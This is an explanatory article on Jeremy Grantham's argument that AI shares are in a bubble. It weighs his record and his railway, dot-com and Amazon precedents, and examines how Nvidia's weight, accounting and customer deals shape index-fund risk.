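# Jeremy Grantham on AI: a real technology, few winning investors, and the market's dependence on Nvidia

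## What Grantham claims about AI shares, and how the claim has fared since 2024

Jeremy Grantham is a British-born investor who co-founded the Boston fund manager GMO in 1977 and is still its long-term investment strategist. Since March 2024 he has argued that artificial intelligence will change the world, perhaps as much as the railways did, and that most people who buy AI shares at today's prices will lose money. He thinks AI's importance will lead to these losses, because when an idea is so obviously important that nobody doubts it, investors put too much money into it, companies build too much, and the shares fall. Up to the summer of 2026 the market went against him, and in July the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, was about 40% higher than on the day his first essay on the subject came out.

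Investors listen to Grantham because he recognised bubbles in Japanese shares, dot-com shares and US housing before they burst. In the late 1980s his firm, GMO, held no Japanese shares, although Japan made up 45% of the foreign-share index it competed against. The Japanese market's price/earnings ratio (share prices divided by a year's earnings) then rose from 45 to 65, and GMO trailed the index by ten percentage points a year for three years before the crash put it far ahead. Grantham told this story on the podcast Excess Returns in May 2026 (*Full Transcript*). The dot-com boom cost GMO more. It began selling US shares at the end of 1997, more than two years before the peak, and lost about half its business. The bet succeeded when the market halved, but none of the clients who had left came back. His timing was closer on housing, which he described as in "genuine bubble territory" in September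 2007, months before the financial crisis, as Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Legendary investor says the AI boom masks a deeper crisis*.

Critics call Grantham a "permabear", someone who always expects prices to fall. He disputes the label, and wanted it in inverted commas in the title of his memoir with the financial historian Edward Chancellor, *The Making of a Permabear*, but others outvoted him. He points out that he urged people to buy US shares in the summer of 1982 and in March 2009, both times very close to the bottom of the market.

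### What GMO means by a bubble

GMO defines a bubble as an asset class whose price, after inflation, is at least two standard deviations above its long-term trend. A standard deviation measures how far a series usually strays from its average or trend. The test uses only the price, so it doesn't require judging the technology or the mood of investors.

Grantham likes to say that such an event turns up once every 44 years in a random series. The figure comes from the normal distribution, in which about 2.28% of values, or one in 44, lie more than two standard deviations above the average. It assumes that each year is a separate draw. But each year's share prices start from the previous year's, so a market far above its trend one December will probably still be above it the next, and the extreme years come in runs. Large moves are also more common than the normal distribution allows. Grantham's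 own list of American bubbles (1929, 1972, 2000 and 2021) has four entries in about a century, while the 44-year figure implies roughly two. The figure gives a sense of how unusual the price is, but it can't be used to estimate when a bubble will end.

He bases this on what happened after past bubbles, and his counts vary with what he is counting. In *Valuing AI*, his January essay with Chancellor, Grantham (2026) refers to over 300 bubbles across every asset class with good records. In May he put the same broad group at well over 200. Some of these never came back down, such as oil, which found a new level after 1970, and Indian shares, which did so as the country's economy became more capitalist. His forecast for the United States rests on a much smaller group, the bubbles in large developed stock markets. He counted 26 of them in Morningstar's *Jeremy Grantham*, a podcast transcript from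 mid-2026, and "something like 27" on Excess Returns. He says every one fell all the way back to its pre-bubble trend.

A clean record over 26 cases is strong evidence, though weaker than if the cases were independent, because national stock markets tend to boom and crash together. A price will also cross its own trend line eventually, and Japan took decades. The American market has not yet returned to trend from its December 2021 peak, and Grantham acknowledges that this has no precedent in the study. He has also softened the prediction a little. In the January essay, the price returns to its historic level, but that same month he told a Bloomberg podcast, as ThinkAdvisor reported, that the market might not even get back to its twentieth-century trend and would just become "a whole lot cheaper".

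### Why a high price should mean a low return

The other half of his case is arithmetic. Grantham (2024) wrote in his March essay, *The Great Paradox of the U.S. Market!*, that doubling the price of an asset halves its future return. For example, an asset that pays $5 a year forever yields 5% at a price of $100 and 2.5% at $200.

The rule holds as long as the $5 stays the same. If buyers have good reason to expect $10 a year, then $200 still yields 5% and nobody has overpaid. Income growth can also bring the return back to 5%, but more slowly. When income grows at a steady rate forever, the return equals next year's income divided by the price, plus the growth rate, so the $200 asset returns 5% if its income grows by 2.5% a year. People who buy AI shares similarly expect profits that past earnings could not show. They disagree with Grantham about whether those profits will arrive and who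 will keep them.

Grantham bases his view on mean reversion, the tendency of unusually high or low prices, profits and returns to move back towards their long-run average. High profits attract competitors, who drive profits down. He compares AI to the room-sized computer that GMO once bought, which gave the firm an edge for two or three years, until every rival had one and it became a cost of doing business. Likewise, he expects early adopters of AI to earn more for a while, but aggregate profit margins (profit as a share of sales) to end up about where they started.

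This is why he objects so strongly to high prices on top of high profits, which he calls double counting. Suppose a company has sales of $100 and a profit margin of 15%, and investors pay 30 times its earnings. It is worth $450. If the margin falls to 10% and investors pay only 20 times earnings, it is worth $200, a fall of 56%. Either change alone would have reduced its value by a third.

Grantham admits that mean reversion has not worked well lately among the market's top companies, though he still sees it in the bottom 90%. A few companies, above all the Magnificent Seven (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla), have kept up extraordinary profits for years. He attributes this to the winner-take-all economics of software and to governments that tolerate monopolies. Defenders of today's prices point to those profits. BlackRock, the world's largest fund manager, argues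 that the big technology companies have real earnings and spend with discipline, and Jerome Powell, as chair of the Federal Reserve, drew the same contrast with the dot-com companies, according to the Miami Herald's *Wall Street veteran warns of epic stock market crash*. This answers the charge that AI is another Pets.com, but not the double-counting argument, which is about what happens when real earnings are also unusually high.

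How expensive shares are depends a little on the measure. The Shiller P/E divides share prices by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the last ten years, which limits the effect of a single good or bad year. Grantham gave it as 34 in March 2024, in the top 1% of its history. By January 2026 it had reached 40, according to Chancellor, who wrote the longer second part of *Valuing AI*. Chancellor puts the average since 1880 at 17.6, the 1929 peak at 32.6 and the record, from early 2000, at 43.5. At a ratio of 40, $100 of shares comes with $2.50 of average past earnings, compared with $5.70 at a ratio of 17.6. On CNBC in June 2026, Grantham instead used the value of the stock market relative to GDP, which stood at 235%. He called it the most expensive market in American history on that basis, according to *Jeremy Grantham warns the AI boom has pushed stocks to a historic valuation peak*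 (Cabili, 2026).

### The interrupted crash

In January 2022, before the AI boom, Grantham told readers that the American market was a bubble about to burst, inflated by pandemic stimulus and "meme stocks" (shares that small investors bid up together online). For most of that year he looked right. The S&P 500 fell by about 25% and the Magnificent Seven by 40% to 50% (his accounts differ). Then OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and investors rushed to buy anything connected with AI.

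In an essay of 11 March 2024, Grantham described a "bubble within a bubble", in which a new bubble in a handful of AI shares had formed inside an older one that had only half deflated. He expected AI, like the internet, to go through early hype and then a long disappointment before the technology delivered, and he cited Amazon, which lost 92% of its value before it came to dominate retailing. His best guess was that the AI bubble would "at least temporarily deflate" and let the older one finish collapsing. He added that there was no clear historical parallel, so history might be a limited guide.

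The dates only partly fit his story. The S&P 500 hit its low on 12 October 2022, seven weeks before ChatGPT appeared on 30 November, and had already regained about 14% by then. Technology shares fit better, since the Nasdaq Composite, which technology companies dominate, did not bottom until late December. ChatGPT probably did rescue those shares, but it is much more doubtful that it rescued the economy. He has also claimed that AI spending accounted for all US economic growth after ChatGPT appeared, and that without it 2023 would have brought a recession and a further 25% fall. That is hard to believe for 2023, when the US economy grew by more than 2%. Chancellor puts the entire capital spending of the biggest data-centre builders, after years of increases, at only 1.3% of GDP.

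### From "slim to none" to "days, weeks or months"

Fortune (2023) reported that Grantham was already speaking of an AI "mini-bubble" in July 2023. His view of prices hardly changed after the March 2024 essay, though he did revise his view of how soon the bubble might end.

In January 2026 he put the chances that AI would not bust at "slim to none". But he was careful about timing. He wrote that month that the main signs of a top were "not yet evident", by which he meant a collapse in the most speculative shares, a clear lead for safe, high-quality companies and, usually, a slower rise in the market as a whole. (Chancellor was bolder in his own part of the essay, and offered a hunch that the investment boom might be near its end.)

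The warning sign Grantham trusts most is a fall in the previous year's most speculative winners while the broad index keeps climbing. In 1929 an index of low-priced shares lost 40% before the October crash, while the S&P rose more than 30%. He found the same pattern in 1972, 2000 and 2021, and at no other time. He thinks professional investors are afraid to leave a rising market, so when they get nervous they move from the most speculative shares into ones likely to survive. Asked in May 2026 whether it was happening again, he replied "absolutely not", because low-quality shares were outperforming high-quality ones. Fortune (2026) noted that month that he had stopped short of sounding the alarm.

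By late June he sounded more urgent. On the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* he said that a break would come "certainly within a few years — and possibly within days, weeks or months", according to Herald Business. The episode's title, *Stock Market EMERGENCY: Sell Your Stocks Now, The Collapse Is Weeks Away!*, was stronger than what he said. His new urgency seems to have come largely from the stock market flotation of the rocket company SpaceX, which he described as the kind of thing one sees around a top. That is a judgement about mood, which is looser evidence than the split in prices he had looked for, and failed to find, a month before.

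Grantham also warned of a possible 70% fall, but reports of the episode differ on what he said might fall. Some applied the figure to the whole market, while the Miami Herald applied it to the most expensive AI shares. The Herald paraphrased him, so his exact meaning remains uncertain. The narrower reading better fits his favourite precedent, the crash after 2000, when the Nasdaq lost nearly 80% and the S&P 500 about half. A 70% fall in the whole US market would be the worst since the early 1930s.

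In July, Grantham told Van Sickle (2026), in *Jeremy Grantham on long-term investing in a short-term market*, that in a hundred years people would write about this moment as they now write about the South Sea Bubble of 1720. When Ray Dalio, the founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, was told in August that Grantham saw the biggest investment bubble in American history, he said "He's right" (Fortune, 2026).

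### The score so far

On 11 March 2024 the S&P 500 closed at about 5,118. It gained 15% over the rest of that year and, according to the figure Grantham gave Van Sickle, another 23% by July 2026. The total rise was a little over 40% in 28 months, before dividends.

Not every technology company shared in it. Cabili reported at the start of July that investors were increasingly worried about whether spending on AI would lead to profits, and Microsoft's shares had hit their lowest price in a year as investors lost patience with the cost of building for AI.

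Someone who sold on the day of the essay and held the money in cash, earning no interest, would have needed the S&P 500 to fall by about 29% from its July 2026 level to break even. Someone who earned interest would have needed a somewhat smaller fall. A 29% fall is well within the range of past busts, but no such fall had happened by that month.

One claim in the essay has failed. Grantham wrote that no sustained rally had ever started from a Shiller P/E of 34, apart from the last 18 months of the Japanese boom and the American boom of 1998 and 1999. By July 2026 the rally that followed had run, with interruptions, for 28 months, longer than either exception.

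He concedes part of this. In May 2026 he said he had been wrong to imply, in early 2025, that American shares would not rise by 25%. But he had also recommended foreign shares at that time as unusually cheap, and by July 2026, on his figures, emerging markets had gained 60% and cheap European shares 45%, against 23% for the S&P 500. Measuring from early 2025 makes his record look slightly better, because American shares beat most foreign markets between the March 2024 essay and the end of that year. Still, a reader who followed all of his early 2025 advice, and moved into foreign shares instead of cash, did better than one who stayed in the S&P 500.

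One fair complaint about Grantham's forecasts is that, without a date, they are almost impossible to refute. If the market rises, the crash is still to come, and any eventual fall looks like proof. Grantham replies that people confuse his saying the market is overpriced with his saying it is about to fall. He has said dozens of times that it was overpriced, by which he means that returns will be poor over about ten years, and he calls it "complete nonsense" to hear that as a promise of imminent collapse. By his count, he has said "now" about a fall only twice, in July 2008 and January 2022. The first call proved right when emerging-market shares fell by half within four months. The second was right for nine months, but the market then recovered its losses and reached new highs.

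The distinction is reasonable, and it makes the claim testable, though not fully until March 2034, ten years after the essay. GMO has passed that kind of test before. In January 2000 it forecast that the S&P 500 would lose 1.9% a year after inflation over the next decade, and Chancellor puts the actual loss at 3.5% a year. The June 2026 remark set an earlier deadline, "certainly within a few years". On any reasonable reading, Grantham will have been wrong if the market has not broken by about 2030.

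### What GMO sells, and what its staff expect

Grantham's advice on what to own has shifted with prices. In March 2024 he favoured high-quality American companies (those with steady profits and little debt), producers of raw materials, climate-related businesses, very cheap shares, and cheaper shares abroad, especially in Japan. By June 2026 he was telling ordinary investors to hold bonds and cash with a little gold and silver, and to look to Japan, Canada and Australia if they wanted shares. A month later he thought even shares in the rest of the world were "a tad overpriced".

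GMO, which manages about $84 billion, earns fees on several of the investments Grantham recommends. The 2024 essay praises its Quality Strategy by name, for beating the S&P 500 by 1.3% a year over a decade, and the firm runs climate and emerging-market funds. The 2026 interviews also helped to sell a memoir. None of this makes his figures wrong, and GMO's experience in the 1990s suggests that a fund manager who wants more clients should be bullish. But readers should bear GMO's financial interest in mind when weighing his advice on where to invest instead.

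His colleagues have been more specific about what could end the boom. In a December 2025 interview carried in Reportify's *AI is a bubble* (2025), Ben Inker, GMO's co-head of asset allocation, said he worried most about what would follow the giant flotations then expected. In *A Catalyst for the AI Bubble Break*, published in GMO's quarterly letter in 2026, Inker and Pease asked whether a rising supply of shares, rather than a loss of appetite for AI, might bring the market down. When huge companies sell shares to the public for the first time, investors have to raise the money by selling shares they already own, unless new savings arrive. Prices could then fall while the technology was still improving and customers were still buying it.

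Inker doesn't think investors have to wait for that. He calls AI an "easy bubble", meaning one that is easy to sidestep, as *Some Bubbles Are Easy* (Excess Returns, July 2026) explained. He considers a bubble easy if investors can avoid the dangerous shares and still hold a portfolio that makes sense if the crash never comes.

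## Railways and Amazon: how a technology can succeed while most of its investors lose

Grantham bases his forecast for AI shares on what happened to investors in earlier technologies, above all the railways and the internet. He thinks these technologies all followed the same course. Investors bid up the shares of a plainly important technology until the price includes decades of future profits. High share prices let companies raise money cheaply, and they all build at once, which leaves them with more capacity than customers will pay for. Competition pushes down what each company can charge, profits disappoint and the shares collapse. Use of the technology keeps growing, however, and a few of the survivors become enormous.

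Grantham argues that the best ideas produce the biggest bubbles. Few people put their savings into an invention that looks doubtful, so such an invention can't attract enough money to cause a glut. Asked about AI in *How to Spot a Market Bubble*, an interview with Benz and Lefkovitz (2024), he said that a real idea gives no protection against a crash and that history suggests "quite the reverse".

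A technology can benefit customers much more than shareholders because competition passes the gains on to customers. If three railways connect the same two towns, passengers get more trains and lower fares, while three groups of shareholders split the income that one group used to keep.

### The railway mania of the 1840s

Britain's first railways, in the 1820s, had no competitors and made high profits. By the mid-1840s the Bank of England had cut its lending rate to 2%, then a record low, and promoters were launching hundreds of companies. Buyers paid about a tenth of a share's price up front and owed the rest in instalments. Britain had about 2,400 miles of railway in 1845. Parliament, which had to approve each line, authorised 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, according to the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010).

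In his part of Grantham's January essay, Chancellor says railway investment peaked at around 7% of national income. In 1847 it came to £44 million, when the national government's entire budget was about £50 million. Grantham told Excess Returns that AI spending is a larger share of the economy than railway spending was, but Chancellor puts spending by the biggest data-centre builders at 1.3% of GDP, well below his figure for the railways.

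Investors could have checked whether the traffic would come. One contemporary calculated that for the newly authorised lines to pay the expected 10%, the industry's revenue and passenger numbers would have to rise at least fivefold in five years. Odlyzko thinks investors were implicitly counting on even more, with revenue rising from £6 million in 1845 to £60 million by about 1850. By 1852 revenue had grown to £15 million, two and a half times its 1845 level. This was strong growth by the standards of most businesses, but revenue was still only a quarter of what the investors needed.

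The lines also cost far more than planned. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, gives the example of the East Anglian Railway, whose promoters told Parliament that 87 miles would cost £764,400 and earn a profit of £58,506 a year, a return of 7.7%. The company built 68 miles for £1,247,382, which brought in £46,694 before expenses in 1855. Even if the company had kept 63% of that revenue as profit, as the plan assumed, the return would have been about 2.4%, less than the 3% on British government bonds in 1844. The East Anglian was an extreme case, though only slightly worse than the average new line.

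Much of the building was duplication, and by the end there were three lines between London and Peterborough and three between Leeds and Manchester. Railway shares fell by 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849 on the index Odlyzko uses, while Chancellor says more than 65%. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York & North Midland that had been issued at £50, had risen to £120 and were down to £20, so even a buyer at the issue price had lost 60%. Chancellor told Excess Returns that investors did better in canals than in railways between 1845 and 1850, even though the railways were about to ruin the canal business.

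Odlyzko disagrees with the many histories that blame the crash on fraud. George Hudson, the chairman of Brontë's railway, did falsify accounts and steal from shareholders, and false accounts hid the poor returns for a while. But profits also plummeted at honest, well-run companies, because they had all joined in the expansion.

The investors were right about the technology. They had imagined a network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1850, and Britain reached about 24,000 miles in the early 1920s. Revenue had passed £109 million by 1905. But they were wrong about the date by half a century, which is enough to ruin an investment. Odlyzko and two other historians of bubbles, William Quinn and John Turner, were less positive when Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, asked them about the common view that some investors lost heavily but Britain at least got its railways.

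### The earlier mania that paid

Grantham says little about the railway mania of the 1830s, which is the best historical evidence against him. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes how British investors committed more than 8% of a year's GDP to new railways because a couple of early lines had succeeded. Share prices soared in 1835 and 1836 and then crashed. At the start of 1840, after years of construction, most of the lines were still worth less than their shareholders had paid in.

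Then the lines opened and attracted traffic. An investor who bought a share in the London and South Western Railway at the outset and paid every later instalment had put in £95.50 by the end of 1843 and owned shares worth £172. Dividends across 52 established companies rose from 4.3% of invested capital in early 1843 to 7.3% in 1847. Odlyzko concludes that investors earned above-market returns, though much less than the promoters had promised.

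The verdict on the railway investments of the 1830s depends partly on the end date, since anyone who kept their shares after 1845 also went through the second crash. But a collapse in prices doesn't prove that the investment was bad. In the 1830s, forecasters counted the existing traffic on roads and canals, and their estimates held up well. The same method failed in the 1840s, when forecasters took too little account of competition between lines. The earlier success also helped cause the later disaster, because investors in 1845 remembered that the sceptics had been wrong the last time.

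### Fibre-optic cable

The internet boom repeated the railway mistake, with a worse miscalculation. Around 2000, telecoms companies justified laying vast amounts of fibre-optic cable by saying that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. Odlyzko, then at AT&T's research laboratory, showed in *Internet growth* that it was doubling only about once a year.

The two rates sound closer than they are. Traffic that doubles every hundred days grows about 12.5 times in a year and nearly 2,000 times in three years. Traffic that doubles yearly grows eightfold in three years. (Chancellor says the industry exaggerated annual growth by a factor of eight, which fits a doubling every 90 days, another version then in circulation. For a hundred days the factor is about six.)

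American companies spent roughly $100 billion on long-distance networks, and much of the capacity lay idle for years. Demand doubled every year, which few industries see, but the companies had built for much faster growth. Many telecoms companies failed, including WorldCom, then the largest bankruptcy in American history, and shareholders lost their money.

### What happened to Amazon's shareholders

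Grantham's favourite example of a survivor is Amazon. In his March 2024 essay, he wrote that the shares rose 21-fold from the start of 1998 to their 1999 peak, then fell 92%. The table follows $100 invested on each of those two dates, using his figures up to the crash and Amazon's share price after that.

| $100 invested | At the 1999 peak | After the 92% fall | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of 1998 | $2,100 | $168 | about $91,000 |
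| At the peak | $100 | $8 | about $4,300 |

The early buyer was still 68% ahead at the bottom. The peak buyer had $8 left of the original $100, and the shares had to reach 12.5 times their low for that buyer to break even. That took until October 2009, almost ten years after the purchase. Yet by the end of 2025 the peak buyer had earned more than 15% a year, about twice the return on the S&P 500 with dividends included. Overpaying for a great company therefore doesn't have to end badly, even for someone who buys at the worst possible time, but in Amazon's case the buyer had to hold on through a 92% loss and wait about a decade to recover it.

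That person also had to choose Amazon. *Bubbles and Crashes*, by Goldfarb and Kirsch, recounts that at the height of the boom investors valued the online toy shop eToys at $7.7 billion, 35% more than Toys "R" Us. The chief executive of eToys boasted that the company was losing money fast on purpose to build its brand. Amazon was also losing a lot of money to grow, and an investor could not easily have told that eToys would be the one bankrupt by 2001. Grantham recalls that about 80% of the internet companies ceased to exist. Similarly, he told Morningstar that a few of Elon Musk's early backers were smarter than everyone else, but that mostly it was a matter of "picking that one out of a hundred".

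A basket of internet shares bought at the peak could have trailed the S&P 500 even if it included Amazon. Suppose an investor put $100 into each of ten companies, and one was Amazon while the other nine went to zero. The $1,000 would have grown to $4,300 by the end of 2025, compared with about $7,500 in the S&P 500. To match the index, roughly one company in six would have had to do as well as Amazon.

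### How general the pattern is

Chancellor lists ten features of a technology mania, adapted from Alasdair Nairn's history *Engines That Move Markets*. A new technology seems to justify extravagant claims at a time of easy money and general optimism, and a rush of publications promotes it. Financiers then create companies to meet the demand for shares, investors abandon the usual ways of valuing them, and far too much capital goes into the still immature technology. The remaining features are fraud and a shakeout.

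Nairn and Chancellor drew the list from famous bubbles, so it fits them well. But it can't be used to estimate how often a technology attracts money and excitement without a crash. That would require also studying technologies that never had a bubble.

Goldfarb and Kirsch studied 88 technologies from the past 150 years and found that a major innovation can produce a bubble but need not. Bubbles depended on how uncertain the technology's commercial future was, whether the technology made a good story, whether novices were buying shares, and whether there were "pure plays", companies whose fortunes depended on that one technology. This weakens Grantham's claim that importance more or less guarantees a crash, because an important technology that spreads inside large, diversified companies gives speculators far fewer pure plays to buy.

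*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* gives Grantham more support. It identifies bubbles in 73% of the innovations studied, with larger bubbles where the innovation was more radical and more visible to the public. But the companies behind the innovations beat their benchmarks from the start of the bubble to its end, including the crash, much as someone who bought Amazon in 1998 was still ahead at the bottom. These companies tended to sell new shares during the bubble, and sold more of them when the bubble was bigger. Investors therefore put in much of their money at high prices, so they can lose money on the average dollar invested even when the average company does well.

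Grantham would also expect poor returns after a steep rise in prices. *Bubbles for Fama*, a 2019 paper by Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You, tested this on 40 cases since the 1920s in which the shares of an American industry had at least doubled in two years and had also far outrun the market. In 21 of them the shares then fell by 40% or more within two years. In the others they often kept rising, so the average return after a steep rise was not unusually low. An investor who sold every time would have missed about as much in gains as he avoided in losses. The study did find that warning signs such as volatile prices and heavy sales of new shares helped predict which rises would end in a crash.

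Lubos Pastor and Pietro Veronesi question whether the investors were foolish. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), they built a model in which prices boom and bust even though everyone is rational. At first a new technology is small and nobody knows how productive it will be. That uncertainty raises the value of the shares, because the possible gains are huge and a failure would hardly affect the rest of the economy. If the technology succeeds and spreads, its risks come to affect the whole economy. Investors then demand a higher return for bearing those risks, so the price falls even though the technology is succeeding. Afterwards the boom and bust look like a bubble, partly because historians study the technologies that succeeded.

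This explains how someone who bought at the peak could lose money without having made a mistake. It fits the railways of the 1840s and the fibre boom less well, because in both cases published figures already showed that the expected demand was implausible, and rational investors would have used them.

The strongest support for "most investors lose" comes from research on the whole stock market rather than on bubbles. In *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (2018), Hendrik Bessembinder examined every American share since 1926 and found that most returned less over their lifetimes than one-month government bills. The best 4% of companies accounted for all the wealth the stock market had created beyond what those bills would have paid. An investor who owns only a few shares will usually miss these companies, in any industry and at any time.

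### Someone who owns the whole market

An index fund owns the winners along with everything else, so its investors don't have to pick them. Grantham has recommended index funds since 1971. He argues that investors as a group can only earn the market's return minus their costs, so the cheapest way to own the market beats most alternatives.

It does not get around the problem of price. Chancellor's figure for the S&P 500 in the decade from January 2000, a real loss of 3.5% a year, adds up to about 30% of an investor's purchasing power. The fund offered little shelter from the technology shares either, since it holds companies in proportion to their market value and so owned most of the favourites when they were dearest. (It did miss Amazon's crash, because Amazon joined the S&P 500 only in 2005.)

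Over a longer period the loss disappeared. From the end of 1999 to the end of 2025, the index returned about 8% a year with dividends, before inflation. A worker who kept investing through the bad decade earned a higher return on the later purchases. Someone who retired in 2000 and had to sell shares every year to cover living expenses did much worse, and may have had little left when the recovery came.

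## Nvidia: the seller of shovels and its weight in the market

About $6 of every $100 put into an S&P 500 index fund now goes into Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train and run AI models. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia's market capitalisation (the total value of its shares) was about $3.7 trillion. The S&P 500 companies together are worth a little over $60 trillion.

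In July 2025, when Nvidia was worth $4 trillion, Grantham compared it on the Master Investor Podcast to "the guy selling the shovels at the peak of the gold rush". He added that "they have no magical monopoly power in the end", Hopkins reported in *Jeremy Grantham On The Mag 7's AI War*. In January 2026 he told a Bloomberg podcast that he guessed Nvidia would lead AI shares down. The others would follow for a while, and several would then recover and "inherit the earth", as Amazon did after its 92% fall, ThinkAdvisor reported.

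Like a shovel seller in a gold rush, Nvidia will keep the profits it has already made even if AI disappoints its customers. But its share price depends on future sales, and disappointed customers will stop buying. The remark about monopoly is a separate argument, that rivals will eventually force Nvidia to charge less. There is little sign of that yet. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia kept about $75 of every $100 of sales after paying to make its products.

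### What a fall would do to an index fund

J.P. Morgan estimated in September 2025 that 30 AI-linked companies made up 44% of the S&P 500's value, a figure Chancellor cites in his part of Grantham's January essay. If those 30 fell by half and every other company stayed level, the index would lose 22%. The other companies would have to rise by 39% to offset that loss.

A fall in Nvidia's shares alone could not do that much damage. Nvidia makes up 6% of the index, so if its share price halved, the index would fall by 3%. But the 30 companies also include Nvidia's biggest customers, so bad news about AI spending would probably hit many of them at once.

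People who own index funds never chose to bet this much on AI. Suppose an index contains one AI company worth $10 and other companies worth $90. If the AI company's value rises to $50 and the others don't move, it makes up about 36% of the index, even though the fund hasn't bought any more shares. About $36 of every $100 that savers add then goes into that company too. Many of them are saving for a pension and have never looked at the fund's holdings.

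Two funds that invest only in chip companies show how much the weights matter. Nvidia makes up 17% of one and 6% of the other. In the week to 4 December, the fund with more Nvidia gained 0.2% and the other 2.6%, according to Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (2026).

### Why customers' spending lifts profits so quickly

The seller of a chip records its whole profit at once, but the buyer spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chip, a practice called depreciation. Chancellor, quoting the strategist Gerard Minack, argues that this timing gap makes profits look better during an investment boom than they will later.

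Suppose customers buy $60 billion of chips that cost $18 billion to make. The seller records a profit of $42 billion straight away. The buyers expect the chips to last six years, so they record a cost of $10 billion a year. Combined profits therefore rise by $32 billion in the first year, even if the buyers have not yet earned anything from AI. If the orders then stop, the seller's profit disappears, and the buyers still record $10 billion of costs in each of the next five years.

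The table shows the effect on combined profits, in billions of dollars, if AI brings in no revenue at all.

| Year | One order, chips last six years | One order, chips last three years | Same order every year, chips last six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +32 | +22 | +32 |
| 2 | −10 | −20 | +22 |
| 3 | −10 | −20 | +12 |
| 4 | −10 | 0 | +2 |
| 5 | −10 | 0 | −8 |
| 6 | −10 | 0 | −18 |

A single order leads to a total loss of $18 billion over the six years, which is what the chips cost to make. Longer-lasting chips only delay the loss. The last column is more worrying for investors, because combined profits shrink every year as the buyers' costs from earlier orders pile up, even though the seller's sales never fall. Profits can keep rising only if orders keep growing or AI starts paying for itself.

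The markup in this example is close to Nvidia's real one. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in its latest quarter and, at its overall margin, made about $80 billion of profit on them before overheads. Customers who expect those products to last six years will record only about $4.5 billion of the purchase price as a cost each quarter.

### How long the chips last

The biggest buyers now expect their equipment to last longer. Chancellor says Meta raised its estimate for servers and AI chips from 3 years to 5.5 between 2020 and 2025, while Google and Microsoft went from 3 to 6. Doubling the estimate halves the yearly cost and raises reported profit, though the company has spent the same amount of cash.

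Chancellor expects progress in chip design to shorten useful lives instead. Nvidia contributes to this whenever it releases a faster system, as it did this autumn with Vera Rubin. If the buyers in the example had to scrap their chips after three years, they would have to write off at once the $30 billion of the purchase price they had not yet depreciated.

An older chip is still worth running as long as customers pay more for its output than its electricity and upkeep cost. A six-year useful life could well be right while computing power is scarce. In a glut it would probably be too long, and owners would have to write off chips just as their revenue was falling.

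### Nvidia's stakes in its customers

Nvidia also invests in some of its customers. In 2025 it signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as OpenAI built data centres. OpenAI would have spent much of the money on Nvidia's products. In early 2026 Nvidia agreed to put $30 billion into an OpenAI funding round instead. It also owns part of CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips.

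Suppose Nvidia buys $10 billion of shares in a customer, which spends all the money on Nvidia chips that cost $2.5 billion to make. Nvidia gets its $10 billion back as sales, reports a profit of $7.5 billion and still owns the shares. If the customer later fails, Nvidia has to write off the $10 billion. It has lost only the $2.5 billion in cash that it spent making the chips, but the write-off cancels the profit it reported earlier.

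Chancellor compares such deals to the dot-com boom, when the equipment makers Nortel and Lucent lent customers money to buy their products and took losses when customers defaulted. He also describes a longer loop in which Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI, OpenAI pays Microsoft for computing, and Microsoft buys Nvidia's chips.

These deals explain only a small part of Nvidia's sales. The $30 billion for OpenAI is about a quarter of what Nvidia sells in three months. The largest cloud and internet companies, most of which make large profits, bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products last quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing. The other $47.5 billion of data-centre sales came from a mix of customers, including specialist AI cloud companies and industrial firms. These sales almost tripled in a year and are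 probably more fragile, because companies like CoreWeave depend heavily on borrowed money.

### Is Nvidia another Cisco?

Chancellor compares Nvidia to Cisco, which sold the equipment that directs traffic around the internet and was briefly the world's most valuable company in 2000. When customers ran out of money, Cisco's sales fell by about 30% in a single quarter of 2001. Its shares lost almost 90% of their value and didn't return to their peak until December 2025. Shareholders who bought at the peak made nothing except dividends for about 25 years, even though Cisco's yearly profit nearly quadrupled over that time.

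Nvidia's shares are far cheaper relative to earnings than Cisco's were at the peak, when investors paid well over 100 times Cisco's yearly earnings. Nvidia earned $2.70 a share in its latest quarter, or $10.80 at a yearly rate, and its shares cost $152.55 at the end of November, about 14 times earnings. If Cisco's price had dropped from 100 times earnings to 14 with no change in its profits, the shares would have lost 86%. Nvidia's shares can't fall that far unless its profits collapse too. A 90% loss would take roughly an 80% fall in profits and a halving of the price/earnings ratio to 7.

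### Whether the profits can last

Nvidia's defenders can cite very strong results. Its latest quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, and net profit also doubled, to $65.3 billion. It expects revenue of about $130 billion in the current quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre chips to China.

Grantham's general argument is that investors double-count when they pay high prices on top of high profits. His examples are October 1929, when they paid 21 times "wonderful earnings", and March 2000, when they paid 35 times record earnings. Nvidia doesn't fit this pattern, because investors who pay only 14 times earnings for a company whose profits have just doubled aren't assuming that those profits will last forever.

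John Higgins of the research firm Capital Economics makes a version of the argument that fits Nvidia better. He said in March that the bubble in technology companies' valuations had arguably already burst, but there might be a rarer kind of bubble "in the earnings themselves" (Rogelberg, 2026, *One AI bubble has already burst*). A price/earnings ratio can't reveal such a bubble, because the inflated profits make the shares look cheap.

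Nvidia's own figures show how this could happen. If competition cut its gross margin (the share of sales left after production costs) from 75% to 50%, while sales and overheads stayed the same, operating profit would fall by 37%. If sales also halved, the total fall would be about 75%, and an investor who had paid 14 times earnings would have paid about 55 times the new earnings.

None of this has happened, but Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter is less impressive than it looks because the quarter has an extra week. Sales per week would rise by only about 4%, compared with 20% in the previous quarter. Nvidia also expects its gross margin to fall to 71% or 72%. A single forecast is weak evidence, though, and Nvidia has usually beaten its forecasts.

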